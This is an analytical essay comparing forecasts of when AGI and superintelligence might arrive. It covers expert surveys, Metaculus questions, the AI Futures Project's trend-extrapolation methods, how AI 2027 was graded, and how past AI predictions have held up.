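AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. They answered 21 months before publication, so their estimate of 2042 does not reflect this year's coding agents or mathematical results.

The researchers' date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey. It moved up to 2047 in the next survey, fourteen months later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a change in the other direction: a small group of researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57 years away.

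A newer and much smaller survey gives far earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years, which puts the middle answer at around 2029. Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not trained for. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by several points.

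The Cybernews answers are also hard to reconcile. About 52 per cent of respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 per cent said it already existed or would exist within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have said both. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but it is hard to see how anyone could predict when it will happen.

### What the panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute set a high bar for AGI. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. (A footnote in the same post words it differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

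The experts' often-quoted date for an even chance of AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, about 40 per cent. If AGI does arrive this century, they gave a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75 per cent chance that it comes before 2065, which work out to 20 and 60 per cent overall. Without the assumption, the even-chance date is about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.

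Panellists were also predicting what other panellists would say. The panel might not agree that an event had happened until years afterwards, or might never agree if the experts keep raising their standards. The institute once confused a forecast of the panel's judgement with a forecast of the event. In its first report, it wrote that experts gave a "rapid" AI scenario a 23 per cent chance of happening by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it later corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge that scenario the closest match. An expert could be certain that the scenario would not happen and still expect nearly a quarter of their colleagues to think that it had.

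### What Metaculus counts as general

Metaculus asks its forecasters when AI will pass specific tests. For the "weakly general" question, a single system has to converse capably by text, pass a test of language comprehension, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question adds a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to expose it as a machine, and the assembly of a complicated model car. The robotics probably accounts for much of the four-year difference between the forecast dates.

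A system could pass all of these tests without being able to do AI research, and an automated AI researcher could fail the model car test. Neither date is therefore much help in estimating when Good's loop might start.

Kurzweil quoted the Metaculus forecast as of May 2022 as 2029, probably from the weaker question. The forecast is now August 2028. It has hardly moved in four years, while the time remaining has fallen from seven years to less than two. Forecasters who were just putting AGI a comfortable distance into the future would have kept moving the date later.

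### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project used to estimate when AI would replace programmers by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, but it was never clear how long a horizon an AI would need before a company could dismiss its programmers. In August 2026 the project added two other methods. One extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch's capabilities index. The other, which the forecasters trust most, does the same for coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

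Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that a company could do without programmers once the speed-up reaches about 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that would be the spring of 2028.

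| Starting speed-up | Extra speed doubles every | Reaches 20 times in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | spring 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| 2 times | 10 months | early 2030 |

The speed-up of 1.2 times is the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, though METR thought its figures were too low because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic have estimated a speed-up of 4 times, which is probably too high. Choosing one figure over the other moves the date by only a year or two, so the method doesn't depend much on a precise estimate.

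A reader's more basic objection, in a comment under the post, was that a programmer who works 20 times faster is still doing the job, so no speed-up shows that the AI could do it alone.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident in them. But the same three forecasters chose the parameters for every method, and they admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was too confident. He cut the chance that AI will replace programmers by January 2030 from 70 per cent to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 per cent to 80 per cent.

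Since August, the group's dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Its members would therefore give later dates if asked when they actually expect it. Companies have already paused work several times this year.

Older models that extend trends in computing also gave early dates. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, an Epoch AI model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch warned that the model's default settings only continued past trends and didn't represent its staff's considered opinion.

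### From AGI to superintelligence

Far fewer people have estimated the time from AGI to something that could cause a singularity. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, recently reposted) describes a survey of 170 people from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence was 10 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 75 per cent within thirty.

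AI Impacts has asked similar questions in each of its surveys. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. The median chance that technology would be advancing about ten times as fast was 20 per cent after two years and 80 per cent after thirty.

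AI Impacts also presented the researchers with an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements speed up further improvements, and within five years technology advances more than ten times as fast as before. A little over half thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Few of the researchers, however, expect such an explosion within two years of human-level AI.

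Forecasters who agree about when AGI will arrive can be decades apart on the singularity because they expect different delays between the two. Suppose two people both expect machines to do every task in 2042. One accepts the median researcher's 2022 estimates of a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of that point and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. A straight line between those estimates gives an even chance at about 24 years, or 2066. The other expects the pace of *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI surpasses the best programmers, and so predicts 2043.

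The time remaining until superintelligence also depends on the starting point. An AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would already outperform most professionals in every office job, and running many fast copies of it would come close to superintelligence. Replacing programmers is a much earlier step, so the AI Futures Project makes separate forecasts for an AI that at least matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task and for superintelligence.

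Its forecasters disagree with their own model about how long these steps take. In August they added the time needed to retrain an AI system before a better algorithm helps, which made the fastest outcomes less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland then shortened the model's estimates, Lifland mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip making and the wider economy. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead set a six-month minimum for the step from automated programming to expert-level AI, to allow for unforeseen delays. In three-quarters of them, he set a maximum of two, five or ten years. So even a group that works on this question full time has to guess at the shortest and longest periods.

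METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on how much AI might speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that the forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed makes that chance look low, although it covers only one company.

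*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, which might compress years of advances into months or less. It describes its evidence as preliminary. Genewein and colleagues think a firmer forecast is hard to make because nobody can yet predict whether AI's contribution will outweigh the rising cost of research, or at what level of ability progress would stall.

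### How past forecasts have turned out

Past predictions of human-level AI have been unreliable. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date and found that over a third expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and like those of earlier predictions that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is convenient for the person making the prediction, because it sounds urgent but they may have retired before anyone can check it.

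Some current dates fit the pattern of predictions that are always about twenty years away. The expert panel's 2050 was 24 years off, and AI Impacts' 2042 was 18 years off when respondents gave it. But if people were saying "twenty years" out of habit, the distance would stay constant. In AI Impacts' surveys it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents were already naming the 2040s more than a decade ago. The dates in the late 2020s and early 2030s are too close to fit the pattern.

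Recent forecasts of particular achievements have instead underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. According to the institute, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

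In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the upper quarter of experts gave about 81 per cent and the lower quarter about 30. About a year after the panel answered, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. If the proof stands, the most sceptical quarter seriously underestimated the chance, and the solution came fourteen years before the 2040 deadline.

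One of the spring panel's forecasts nearly came true within three weeks. On 20 April the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests that a computer or a judge can score. They are weaker evidence about AGI, since companies can train AI for a test much more easily than for a whole job. A forecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad might still be right that surgeons will be hard to replace.

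*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, is one of the few forecasts detailed enough to check month by month. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail.

In August the authors graded it and found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, AI would replace programmers in mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year, and at 60 per cent it would do so in early 2028. They considered the section on automated coding in early 2026 very accurate. But they had expected China to merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, which apparently hasn't happened. They had also expected AI companies to be secure against cybercrime gangs and disgruntled employees,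 and they don't think the companies are.

The authors graded their own work, though they published the details so that others can check it. The larger problem is that the scenario's first eighteen months mostly continued existing trends, while its boldest claims, in which AI research speeds up enormously, concern 2027 and later. A forecast can be roughly on schedule in the early period and still be wrong about that speedup.

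### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who work on AI may have chosen the field because they expected a lot from it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent optimists. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. It found that most groups of researchers answered its 2023 survey at similar rates, which counts against the idea that only enthusiasts replied. But similar response rates can't correct for any tendency of optimists to become AI researchers.

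AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because it draws on published papers and those companies now publish less. Company staff tend to expect faster change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about when it might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth.

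Murphy and colleagues found a similar gap between their panel and the heads of AI companies, whose warnings of imminent superintelligence went far beyond most of the panel's forecasts. They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement among experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts would therefore make the average more precise, but it wouldn't make the experts more certain.

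Staff at AI companies often own shares, so they, like their bosses, gain if investors believe AGI is close. University researchers may have spent their careers on methods that language models have displaced, which gives some of them a reason to hope the models will stall. Members of the AI Futures Project are known for *AI 2027* and would look foolish if nothing like its scenario happened.

Company staff also know things that others don't. They use models months before the public does, and published papers would not have revealed the speed-up that METR found inside Anthropic.
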